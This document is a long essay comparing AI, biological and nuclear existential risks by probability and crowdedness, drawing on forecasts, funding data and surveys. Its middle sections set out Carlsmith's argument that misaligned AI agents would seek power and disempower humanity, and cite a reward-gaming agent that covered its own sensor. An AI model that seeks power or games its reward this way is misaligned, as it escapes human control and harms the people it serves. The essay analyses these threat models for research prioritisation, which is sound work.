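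The choice of estimates matters most when AI is moderately crowded. If AI had ten times the effort of each of the other risks, it would not be the next researcher's top priority under any of the three sets of estimates, although it is the largest risk in all of them. The order would be biological risk, AI, then nuclear war under Ord's figures; biological risk, nuclear war, then AI under the experts'; and nuclear war, AI, then biological risk under the superforecasters'.

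The tournament's participants did consider AI the best place for extra effort in 2022. When the organizers asked how to divide an additional $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. When they asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the risks, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war in their final answers. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute suggest that participants thought AI was underfunded at the margin. If so, participants preferred AI partly because the field was uncrowded at the time, and that reason weakens as the field grows.

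Participants also stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded raised their median estimate of extinction risk from about 0.2% to 1% when told to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Comparing 1% with their original nuclear figure would raise the break-even ratio from 5 to about 14. However, the survey question was not limited to extinction caused by AI, so some of the increase may reflect other dangers.

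### What the probabilities measure

The figures in the table are the chances that a catastrophe happens, allowing for whatever people will do about it. Williams notes that participants had to guess which policies governments would adopt. Cotton-Barratt's formula instead uses the chance that humanity has to face the risk at all, which is higher because people may face the risk and solve the problem.

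Ranking problems by the chance of facing them, instead of by the risk that remains after people try to solve them, can change the order. Ord puts the remaining risk at 10% for AI and 3.3% for biology. Suppose people have a 50% chance of solving the AI problem before the danger arrives and an 80% chance of solving the biological one. The chances of facing the two problems must then be 20% and about 17%, which lowers the break-even ratio between them from 3 to 1.2. An institute that believes AI is the harder problem to solve should therefore expect a smaller lead for it than Ord's numbers imply.

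Even the basic forecasts may be badly wrong. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. If forecasters inflated every small probability by the same factor, the break-even ratios would not change, but if they inflated the smallest probabilities most, the risks would look more alike than they are and the ratios would be too low.

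Participants who gave higher estimates for one risk also tended to give higher estimates for others, perhaps because some people think the world is generally fragile. Both estimates in a ratio should therefore come from the same people. Combining a sceptic's figure for AI with Ord's for pandemics could produce a ranking that neither of them believes.

### Disputed arguments for AI risk

AI has the least settled probability of the three risks. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives public estimates ranging from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the view of Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, that an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. On LeCun's view, the break-even ratio between AI and nuclear risk is well below 1, so the next researcher should work on AI only if it is the less crowded field.

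*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) criticizes the main argument for a high figure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a standard version of that argument in six steps: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned agents, whose goals are acceptable to people, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) they will eventually disempower all of humanity; and (6) this will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that the first four steps all hold at about 14%, and the chance that all six do at 5%.

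The argument depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all pursue power because power is useful for nearly any goal. Thorstad separates three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

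Only the last supports Carlsmith's conclusion, and it doesn't follow from the others. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Defenders of the argument reply that AI developers can't specify human values precisely, so an agent may learn goals that leave out such scruples. For example, one agent rewarded for minimizing the number of visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that agents will have somewhat mistaken goals, but thinks examples like this come from simple systems and don't come close to showing that an agent would accept the end of human control. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible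 moral reasons. He also concludes that theorems about power-seeking don't establish the strong claim either.

GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update to his book, agrees that language models have learned a great deal about human values from text, but thinks the remaining challenge is "making them care." A model can explain why an act is wrong without that explanation affecting what it does. Thorstad's criticism also applies only to power-seeking agents, and Hendrycks and Mazeika list other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to build weapons or to impose their own values permanently.

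Thorstad shows that a premise lacks support, which should lower its probability but not to zero. Suppose he persuades an institute to lower its estimate that aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI from Carlsmith's 40% to 10%, and its estimate that misaligned agents then seek power in damaging ways from 65% to 20%. The whole sequence becomes 13 times less likely, and the same reduction would take Ord's 10% estimate for AI risk to about 0.8%. The risk from AI would then be about a quarter of the risk from engineered pandemics but still nearly eight times the risk from nuclear war.

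Further debate may not settle the probability of an AI catastrophe soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed the risk together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and barely converged. Answering even the most informative question they could expect to resolve by 2030 would close only about one percentage point of the gap.

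An institute that can't tell who is right should average the probabilities, because the value of its work is proportional to them. If it has 90% confidence in the sceptics and 10% in the concerned group, its estimate would be 2.1%, nearly 18 times the sceptics' figure. This strengthens the case for working on AI risk, because a modest chance that the high estimates are right keeps the average high. But the institute must treat the other risks the same way, and the experts' forecasts would raise the average for biological risk too.

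### Damage short of extinction

The probability that a nuclear war causes extinction does not measure the harm the war could do if people survive. Survivors might rebuild under worse governments or be less able to deal with the next danger, so humanity could still lose much of what it might have achieved.

Leaving out catastrophes that don't cause extinction matters more for nuclear war than for AI. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4% and of nuclear extinction at 0.074%, so they expected about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction. For AI catastrophes, they expected more than 1 in 6 to do so. Ord gave nuclear war a low figure partly because he knew of no scientific account of how an all-out war with current arsenals could cause extinction, and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilization.

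Suppose each catastrophe that people survive destroys 5% of the value of humanity's future. Adding this loss to the superforecasters' extinction figures raises nuclear risk from 0.074% to 0.27%, and AI risk from 0.38% to 0.47%. The break-even ratio falls from 5 to 1.7. If each such catastrophe destroyed more than about 14% of that value, nuclear war would be the larger risk.

Those who put AI first can answer that extinction figures also leave out AI's other harms. AI systems could take permanent control while most people remained alive, which is an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition but not an extinction. Nobody has shown how much a survivable nuclear war would reduce humanity's long-term prospects, so an institute has to guess how much to adjust the figures for both risks. The objection has less force against Ord's figures, where the break-even ratio starts at 100. Even if lasting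 damage made nuclear war ten times as bad as he estimated, AI would rank above it until AI received ten times as much effort.

Nuclear risk has also grown since Ord wrote his book. He cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the prospect of a new arms race, and the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for nuclear peace and arms reduction work. A higher nuclear risk lowers AI's break-even ratio, and the loss of funding makes AI more crowded relative to nuclear work. Both changes strengthen the case for nuclear work, but Ord gave no new probability for calculating by how much.

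### Links among the risks

The calculations so far treat AI, disease and nuclear war as separate dangers, but AI could increase the risk of the other two. Clancy describes evidence that the main obstacle to bioweapons has been the difficulty of biological research rather than access to materials, and AI could reduce that difficulty for people who lack specialist skills. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention military discussions about giving AI systems decisive control over nuclear silos, and the danger that an accident in an automated retaliation system could start a major war.

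War between major powers can also affect AI risk. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group said that such a war by 2030 would greatly change their estimates of AI risk. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that it might lead governments to spend heavily on AI, as the Second World War led to the Manhattan Project. Someone who helps to prevent a great-power war may therefore reduce AI risk without researching AI.

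Forecasters disagree about how to count catastrophes that involve both AI and another risk. One member of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a million deaths if superintelligence arrived within ten years, counting wars fought with AI, but noted that this figure overlapped with the group's forecast for war. In the 2026 survey, experts who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. Those who attributed a smaller share to AI thought the main dangers from other sources were independent of it. Part of the difference between the two groups comes from how they classify the overlapping cases.

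The choice of where to record a shared risk can change a break-even ratio even when everyone agrees about what will happen. Suppose one percentage point of Ord's AI risk and one point of his biological risk are the same event, a pandemic that someone designs with the help of AI. Recording it only under AI leaves 10% for AI and 2.3% for biology, a ratio of 4.3. Recording it only under biology leaves 9% and 3.3%, a ratio of 2.7. If AI had 3.5 times the staff, the next researcher would belong in AI under the first method and in biology under the second.

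An institute can avoid the problem by asking what each project would prevent. Research that makes AI agents share human goals would do little to stop a terrorist who uses an obedient system to design a virus. Better air filtration might protect people from that virus, and from others designed without AI. Removing dangerous biological knowledge from AI models might reduce the same risk, but the people able to do it would probably come from an AI team. The institute should credit each project for every catastrophe it makes less likely, whichever category the catastrophe falls under. It should measure crowding by how much work others are doing to block the same route to catastrophe.

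## The view that crowding is a poor guide to marginal value

Even an exact count of the people working on an existential risk may poorly predict what one more person would achieve. Sceptics of neglectedness give three reasons: a field may be crowded because it is promising, some problems bring benefits only once they are fully solved, and progress on one existential risk makes it more worthwhile to reduce the others.

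Most sceptics accept that returns often diminish, but they would judge the best available project directly instead of estimating its value from the number of people already working in the field. Their critics reply that a director can do this for a concrete project but not for a whole field, which contains too many possible projects to examine. Other people's plans also affect a project's value. A poll on public attitudes to AI safety may be important and easy to run, but if several think tanks are about to run the same poll, paying for another one changes little.

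### What other people's choices reveal

Suppose the institute considers AI and biological risk equally promising, and ten times as many people work on AI. Under logarithmic returns, the next researcher does ten times as much good on biological risk. But the people who chose AI may have known something that the institute doesn't.

A simple model splits the merit of a cause (its scale and tractability combined) into m, the part the institute can see, and u, the part it can't. The unseen part may be positive or negative. If r is the effort that others make, then

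$$\text{impact} = (m+u)\ln r, \qquad \text{expected marginal value} = \frac{m + E[u \mid m, r]}{r}$$

The term E[u | m, r] is the average unseen merit of causes with the same visible merit and the same effort.

If other people choose causes at random, or for reasons unrelated to merit, we can learn nothing about u from their effort. In that case u averages zero, expected marginal value is m/r, and neglectedness should get full weight.

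If other people are rational, fully informed and share the institute's values, they will move money and staff towards any cause with a higher marginal value until every funded cause offers the same. A cause with ten times the effort must then have ten times the merit, and neglectedness predicts nothing among funded causes. Causes that receive nothing would be worse than the rest, because informed people have rejected them. (This last claim needs a different returns curve. With ln r, the first unit of effort is infinitely valuable, so nobody informed would leave a cause empty.)

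Real funders and researchers are somewhere in between. If a tenfold difference in effort indicates, on average, a twofold difference in unseen merit, the advantage of biological risk in the example falls from tenfold to fivefold. Cotton-Barratt's formula put a 1% risk with 50 researchers ahead of a 10% risk with 1,000 by only a factor of two, so a twofold difference in unseen merit would remove that advantage.

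The three-factor formula can accommodate all this only if the assessor rates crowded fields as more tractable. The solvability scores 80,000 Hours published were once nearly the same for every problem, which amounts to treating other people's choices as uninformative.

The disagreement is partly about whether people choose fields as well as they choose tasks. The usual case for diminishing returns assumes that people do the best tasks in a field first, but people who choose tasks that well might also be expected to choose the best field. Defenders of neglectedness answer that people choose tasks far more carefully than fields. A virologist may choose well among virology projects without ever having compared pandemics with nuclear war. Returns would diminish even if everyone in a field picked tasks at random, as long as a newcomer could recognize the best of those left.

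Defenders also point out that a low stock price is informative because many analysts have examined the company, whereas a project to reduce existential risk may lack money because nobody has looked at it. This explanation is more plausible for new topics in AI safety than for nuclear security, which governments and universities have studied for decades.

Even well-informed people may divide resources badly. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks. Participants knew the probability of each disaster and how much spending would reduce it. On average they spread the money more evenly than they should have and gave too little to the disasters humanity was least likely to survive. They did no better when told how many times full funding would multiply the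 chance of avoiding each disaster.

If real funders also spread resources too evenly, the crowded field may be the better choice. Suppose AI deserves ten times as much effort as biological risk but receives only three times as much. The next researcher would then do about 3.3 times as much good on AI as on biological risk. The participants were members of the public solving an artificial problem, so the study doesn't show that foundations or governments make the same mistake.

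### Neglect caused by different values

Sceptics who accept the model propose replacing neglectedness with a narrower criterion, which is whether others neglect a cause because they value its results less. That kind of shortage has nothing to do with unseen merit, so the institute can give it full weight. If biological risk has a tenth of AI's staff, and different values explain a factor of five of the tenfold gap, the institute can count that factor in full and be suspicious of the remaining factor of two.

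According to 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), someone who cares about a result K times as much as society does should expect work towards it to be K times as effective as other investments, all else being equal.

In the example of animal suffering, K is 10, meaning that someone cares about it ten times as much as society does. Suppose society considers preventing ten units of suffering as good as building one clinic. Society invests until its last dollar does equal good everywhere by its own standards, so preventing the ten units costs the same as building the clinic. The person who cares ten times as much thinks preventing a single unit is as good as building a clinic, and can therefore do ten clinics' worth of good for the price of one. The same reasoning applies to politicians' attention and academics' reputations.

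The argument depends on society being almost willing to pay for the opportunity. If society has never seriously considered it, the opportunity may not be any good. Society is also made up of many investors, so the argument depends on how much more the newcomer cares than the marginal investor, the person who cares least about the cause and still finds it worth supporting. 80,000 Hours gave the result some weight but was unsure how much, because it did not know how important this kind of neglect was compared with other considerations, or how easy it would be to investigate.

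### How far governments and companies share the concern

People disagree about how much worse extinction would be than a catastrophe with survivors. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, Alexandrie and Eden attribute to the philosopher Derek Parfit the view that extinction would be an immense loss to people now alive, but that the loss of all later generations would be even greater. On this view, a government that counts only its living citizens leaves out most of the harm.

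It also leaves out foreigners. A country with 4% of the world's people receives 4% of the immediate benefit when it reduces extinction risk, but nearly all the benefit when it improves its own hospitals. An institute that counts everyone alive today would therefore value the reduction 25 times as highly as that government does, even before counting future generations.

Companies have even less reason to pay for protection from extinction. A developer whose AI system makes expensive mistakes loses customers, so it has a motive to fix ordinary faults, but it can't sell protection from extinction to people who will benefit whether or not they buy. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2007 passage in which Matheny describes extinction risks as market failures of this sort. It also reports a survey of AI researchers in which 48% wanted society to give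 more priority to reducing AI's risks and 12% wanted less. So the neglect of AI safety at that time probably didn't result from well-informed people dismissing it.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even with a probability of catastrophe as low as Yann LeCun's. That is trillions of dollars, whereas the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. The paper concludes that underinvestment is "colossal." But the 10% is what the planner would pay to remove the whole risk, so it shows that the problem is large but not how much another researcher could do about it.

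These arguments help to explain why existential risk as a whole receives little effort, but they do less to rank the three risks. If governments undervalue protection from AI, pandemics and nuclear war by the same factor, K is the same for each and cancels out of the comparison. K may be smaller for pandemics and nuclear war, because governments have ordinary reasons to control disease and avoid nuclear attack, although much of the work they pay for would do little to prevent extinction.

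K may also be close to 1 for the projects an institute is considering. If a philanthropic funder already supports work on all three risks for the sake of future generations, that funder is the marginal investor and cares about those generations roughly as much as the institute does. *everything is neglected* similarly proposes judging neglect against a donor's realistic alternatives and the limits of the donor's moral concern, rather than in the abstract.

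### Problems that pay only when finished

Some work has little value until it is complete. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, and research on controlling advanced AI might be similar if any remaining error would be fatal. Sceptics call these clustered-value problems because nearly all the value comes from finishing the last step. They argue that someone has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, so every hour of work is equally valuable, however many people have already worked on the problem.

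Dividing the credit equally among researchers does not give the marginal value of adding more. Suppose a problem needs exactly 1,000 researcher-years before the danger arrives, and the institute can supply 100. If others will supply 950, the institute's contribution determines whether the work is finished in time. If others will supply 500, the work will fall short even with the institute's help, and if they will supply 1,200, it will be finished without it. When the total required is known, the institute should look for a field that is nearly large enough, which could easily be the more crowded one.

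If nobody knows where the finishing line is, Cotton-Barratt's one-problem model applies, and expected returns can diminish smoothly even though actual progress is all or nothing. How much this helps the case for neglectedness depends on how uncertain people are. Suppose the institute's beliefs about difficulty form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1,000 researcher-years. If people will have done R researcher-years of work by the time the danger arrives, the chance that one more is decisive is proportional to

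$$\frac{1}{R}\exp\left(-\frac{\left(\ln (R/1000)\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ is the width of the curve. This chance rises with R up to 1,000 × e^(−σ²) and falls after that.

| Range with about a two-thirds chance of containing the true difficulty (researcher-years) | Total effort at which one more researcher-year is most likely to be decisive | Effect on that chance of raising total effort from 100 to 1,000 |
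|---|---|---|
| 500 to 2,000 | 620 | About 25 times as high |
| 333 to 3,000 | 300 | About 10% lower |
| 100 to 10,000 | 5 | About a sixth as high |

If the institute knows the difficulty to within a factor of two, the sceptics are right and it should prefer the crowded field. If the uncertainty is a factor of three, crowding hardly matters over this range. If it is a factor of ten, crowding substantially reduces the next researcher's value, but by less than the tenfold that logarithmic returns imply.

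Research on existential risks probably belongs in the last row. Dividing a problem into parts may not narrow the range much either, because a single part may contain nearly all the difficulty, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out. Political work is often closer to the first row. If a bill needs 51 votes and campaigners can count their supporters fairly accurately, another lobbyist may be more useful to a campaign with 48 votes than to one with 10.

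Another kind of all-or-nothing problem resembles a lottery. If each researcher has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the solution, the next person raises the chance of success by 0.0099 percentage points when 100 people are already working on it, and by 0.0090 points when 1,000 are. Having ten times as many researchers therefore reduces the next person's value by about 9%, instead of 90%.

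This result also depends on knowing the odds. Suppose each researcher's chance of success is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If the first 1,000 people fail, the higher figure becomes very unlikely, and the next person's estimated chance falls from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 10,000.

What earlier researchers tried also matters. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models a researcher who divides effort among approaches of unknown quality, where failure may mean either that an approach was bad or that the problem is hard. Suppose the approach everyone has used had an even chance of being good, and the problem had an even chance of being easy enough for a good approach to have solved it by now. Before anyone started, a different approach with the same odds had a 25% chance of success for the same amount of work, and after the first approach's failure it still has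 about a 17% chance. A thousand people who all tried one method may therefore have done little to reduce the value of trying another.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, objects more generally that returns curves differ in scale and shape, so the same amount of past effort can leave different marginal returns in different fields. A thousand people might do all the useful work on one tropical disease but barely begin to reform global governance. Feng argues that neglectedness is a valid criterion when benefits are modular, additive and independent, as with bed nets against malaria, but may mislead where early work makes later work more productive.

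### When reducing one risk makes another more important

Preventing a nuclear war achieves less if a pandemic is going to destroy humanity anyway, so reducing one risk makes reducing the others more valuable. *A formalization of negelectness and it's implications* lists this as a possible source of increasing returns. Some sceptics conclude that the formula should replace neglectedness with "leverage," the difference that one more person makes, which need not fall as a field grows. The new name avoids a wrong assumption about returns, but the institute still has to estimate the same quantity.

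If two independent risks have probabilities a and b, humanity survives both with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), so reducing a by d raises the chance of survival by d(1 − b). If other people cut b from 20% to 10%, the factor 1 − b rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and work on the first risk becomes 12.5% more valuable. By comparison, under logarithmic returns, doubling the effort on the first risk halves the value of adding another researcher there.

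The interaction could offset that loss only if the other risk started at 50% or more, because otherwise the chance of surviving it, 1 − b, could not double. The effect is large when the other risk is very high. If AI were 99% likely to destroy humanity, eliminating a 1% biological risk would raise the chance of survival only from 0.99% to 1%. Without the AI risk, eliminating the biological risk would raise it from 99% to 100%.

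The interaction also tends to favour the less crowded risk. Past work that reduced b raised the value of work on a, but not the value of further work on b, which depends on 1 − a and so has not changed.

Elga and colleagues derived a rule for dividing a budget in this situation. If returns are constant, the next dollar should go to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival chance to "addressability," the increase in survival chance that the whole budget would buy. In one of their examples, the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%).

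Such low chances of survival make the interaction look more important than it probably is. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader noted that humanity had less than a one in a thousand chance of surviving all three disasters in the paper's example. Elga agreed that the effect is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small reduction in the larger risk is worth 10% more than an equal reduction in the smaller one. At 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more.

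By Ord's estimates, the chance of surviving is 90% for AI risk and 99.9% for nuclear risk. Allowing for the interaction would raise the break-even ratio between AI and nuclear risk from 100 to about 111, and that between AI and biological risk from 3 to about 3.2. Both changes are far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

*What's the best way to allocate resources towards decreasing existential risk?* gives another reason to work on the larger of two risks: halving a 20% risk is probably easier than eliminating a 10% one, although both remove ten percentage points. This is a claim about tractability and would hold even if the risks did not interact.

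The interaction can be much stronger over many centuries. Suppose every century is equally valuable and, if humanity survives this one, it will face a 20% risk of extinction in each century that follows. It can then expect to survive five centuries in total, including this one. If people permanently cut the later risk to 10%, the expected total rises to ten centuries, and preventing a catastrophe today becomes twice as valuable. That would fully offset a doubling of effort under logarithmic returns. But the lower later risk raises the value of preventing an AI catastrophe, a pandemic or a nuclear war in the same proportion, so it strengthens the case for working on existential risk without changing which of the three the institute should choose.

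## The view that a group should look for neglected work within each risk

Some funders and researchers think it is a mistake to rank whole risks, because each researcher works on one project within a risk, such as a hotline between two governments or a test for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The number of people working on the whole risk doesn't show how thoroughly others have covered that project, if at all. A group could therefore find parts of a crowded risk that almost no one works on, or find nothing useful to do in a neglected one.

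### Estimating a project's value directly

One version of this view would drop the three-factor formula wherever funders can estimate marginal value directly. Its supporters argue that those funders don't need to measure the whole problem, count everyone who works on it or assume that returns diminish.

Jason Matheny estimated that a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would do as much good as saving lives at $2.50 each. Anyone can compare that figure with the cost of saving lives in other ways without knowing how many people study asteroids.

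A rough lower limit on the value of research can be enough to show that it beats an alternative. The development economist Lant Pritchett estimated that employing all the world's economists for 50 years would cost about $300 billion, and that China's change of economic policy produced $14 trillion in extra output. If economists raised the chance of that change by four percentage points, the expected gain was $560 billion, or about $1.87 for each dollar spent. That is more than the $1.72 returned by a well-regarded anti-poverty programme, even if economists achieved nothing else.

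Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, developed a procedure for use when nobody can make a direct estimate. Users first rank problems by the ratio of their size to the effort they receive. They then judge whether other influences on progress, such as political opposition and the need for coordination, are strong enough to overturn that ranking. When a lot is at stake, supporters of direct estimates would also examine the arguments about, for example, whether technical research on AI safety can make progress at all.

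Direct estimates are much harder to make for nuclear war than for asteroids, because astronomers can work out how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has observed a nuclear war escalating. When Founders Pledge studied nuclear risk, it concluded that experts often can't rank the available projects, and it went back to using neglectedness to choose among them.

### Nuclear risk after the first weapon

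Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* (2023) places work on nuclear risk on a timeline where "boom" is the first use of a nuclear weapon. Disarmament and efforts to stop the spread of weapons fall to the left of boom, while keeping a limited war from growing, negotiating its end and feeding the survivors fall to the right. Some work, including deterrence, belongs on both sides.

The case for working on the right begins with how much the possible wars differ in size. If a terrorist attack with a nuclear weapon would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war a billion, preventing the war is worth 10,000 times as much as preventing the attack. Most of the harm, and nearly all of the existential risk, would come from a war that grew very large, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can stop a small war from growing.

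To find out how much philanthropists spend on right-of-boom work, Founders Pledge went through the nuclear grants in a database of peace and security funding and added others it knew of. Even when it counted doubtful cases as right of boom, it found that this work received no more than one-thirtieth of the field's philanthropic funding. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, said he would be surprised if the share were that high.

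The grants on its list total about $16.7 million, roughly three-quarters of which paid for research on the climatic effects of nuclear war or on producing food afterwards. Of the grants it classed as clearly right of boom, only one, for $400,000, was explicitly for research on controlling escalation. The most neglected work is therefore a much narrower category than "right of boom".

The count leaves out governments. US Strategic Command, which plans for nuclear war, does some of this work in secret, and Founders Pledge could not measure how much. But the secret work may not be extensive. In *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, Ruhl (2023) retells a story about the strategist Herman Kahn, who told a Pentagon audience in the 1970s that his institute had the world's experts on ending a nuclear war. When an official asked how anyone could be an expert on that, Kahn answered that two of his junior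 staff had spent a couple of days on it, which was more thought than the whole Defense Department had given it. Acton also sees official interest as a reason to do the research, since policy is easier to change on a subject the government already cares about.

Founders Pledge considers eight explanations for the small budget, to judge whether the neglect is "undue", meaning unrelated to how much good the work would do. Several suggest that it is. Some funders see disarmament as an end in itself, foundation boards dislike the association with Cold War hawks, and analysts don't propose projects that they expect funders to reject. Two others would be good reasons to avoid the work, namely that limiting a nuclear war might be impossible and that studying how to do it might make war more likely.

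To the first objection, Founders Pledge replies that nobody knows whether escalation can be controlled, and that accidents could start a war however hard people try to prevent one. These points justify some research, but an institute should still discount its estimate of the work's value by the chance that escalation can't be controlled.

The second worry is more serious, because the research could do harm. According to a study that Founders Pledge quotes, Chinese strategists believe that nobody could control a nuclear war once it began, and this belief restrains leaders from even limited nuclear use. Research that persuaded the strategists otherwise might remove that restraint. Founders Pledge answers that civil defence could also deter an attacker by making the results of a strike less certain, and that more research could show which effect is larger. An institute could reduce the danger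 by choosing projects that help leaders communicate in a crisis rather than projects that make a limited war look safe to fight.

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* makes the general argument that funders who can't tell which strategies work best should prefer the neglected ones. This is the case for neglected risks applied to strategies within a risk, and it is open to the same objection, that other funders may have had good reasons for their choices. The list of explanations is meant to answer that objection by examining the reasons one at a time, which is easier for a narrow topic than for a whole risk.

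A direct estimate is also easier to make for a narrow topic. One example is unofficial dialogues, in which current, former and likely future officials of rival powers meet privately. According to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, philanthropists give just $1 million to $4 million a year to such dialogues involving the United States. Founders Pledge is one of their largest funders and raises money for them, so it has an interest in presenting them as a good opportunity. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, Ruhl (2023) said that only one such dialogue between the United States and China dealt with strategic nuclear issues, and that another would cost about $250,000 a year.

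Suppose a second dialogue would cut the existential risk from nuclear war by one part in 1,000. Ord estimated that risk at 0.1%, so the dialogue would reduce absolute risk by one in a million. An AI project that cost the same would match this by cutting a 10% risk by one part in 100,000. The institute can then ask whether the dialogue is likely to achieve a hundred times the proportional reduction. It can take into account how few dialogues already exist, since a second dialogue probably adds more than a twentieth one would.

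### Biological risk and the worst pandemics

Governments and foundations spend billions on health security, so biological risk as a whole looks crowded. But Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2023) finds that this spending disproportionately neglects the worst pandemics, which could do more harm than many smaller ones combined.

The mismatch matters especially for extinction. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* assumes that technology accounts for more than 99% of the biological risks that could cause human extinction. Natural selection favours pathogens that reproduce well, not ones that kill everybody, and humanity has lived with natural pathogens for hundreds of thousands of years. A programme that prepares hospitals for influenza may save many lives but do little against a pathogen designed to defeat vaccines.

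*How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* (2024) estimates that about 4% of philanthropic spending on biosecurity goes to priorities specific to catastrophic risks, such as preventing bioterrorism, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and using ultraviolet light to disinfect indoor air. Funders connected with effective altruism probably provide more than 80% of that money. The 4% figure is rough, because it is based on about 40 hours of work and assumes that each large foundation divides its money equally among its stated interests.

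Some of the other 96% of spending may also reduce the risk from the worst pandemics, since better methods of detecting outbreaks or making vaccines quickly can help against both natural and engineered diseases. If a tenth of that spending is just as useful against the worst pandemics as the labelled 4%, the relevant effort is 13.6% of the total, more than three times the labelled amount. The next dollar would therefore not necessarily do 24 times as much good in the 4% as in the other 96%.

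The same analysis warns against ranking biosecurity measures by their funding, because a measure's value depends so much on the threat and the place. Testing sewage might detect an engineered disease that spreads silently in a country with modern treatment plants, but it would be much less useful where few such plants exist. The analysis instead looks for combinations of threat, pathogen and setting that everyone has missed. Most foundations concentrate on natural outbreaks and funders in effective altruism on engineered ones, so both groups may neglect work on smallpox or drug-resistant diseases that would help with both kinds of outbreak.

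Because threats are uncertain, Founders Pledge favours measures that work against almost any pathogen, such as better protective equipment and germicidal lights. An institute that can't predict which pathogen someone will release has good reason to do the same, however much money each measure receives.

### AI risk and the survey of safety leaders

For AI, the best recent evidence about which parts are neglected is a survey of opinion. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, surveyed its attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. The organizers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into each kind of risk, and scored the answers from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

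Respondents wanted the largest increase in work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. That category averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on it. Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that has dominated the field, averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

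In a separate question, respondents could choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. The most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth.

A critic of the results thought the question about effort was ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined a larger total and voted for more of nearly everything, while others may have assumed a fixed total, so that more effort for one category meant less for another. Someone who wanted technical work to grow and governance to grow faster might answer +1 and +2 on the first reading, but −1 and +1 on the second. The average of −0.14 therefore doesn't show that attendees thought another researcher on misaligned AI would do harm, or even little good. The order of the categories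 is more reliable than the signs, because such a respondent would put governance first on either reading.

The same critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and had recommended memos arguing for more work on AI-enabled seizures of power. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes later decided which memos were prominent. These points do not make the 59 volunteers representative of the field. One respondent also explained that the answers "focus primarily on which ones seem most neglected". Treating the survey as independent evidence of marginal value and then adding a bonus for neglectedness would therefore count neglectedness twice.

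The results are still useful to an institute choosing a topic within AI, since these people know the field well and mostly want it to expand outside its largest part. But several of the sub-fields they favour need campaigners or diplomats. Ten technical researchers might do more good in a crowded area that suits them than in a less crowded one where they would be beginners.

### Money that arrives after a crisis begins

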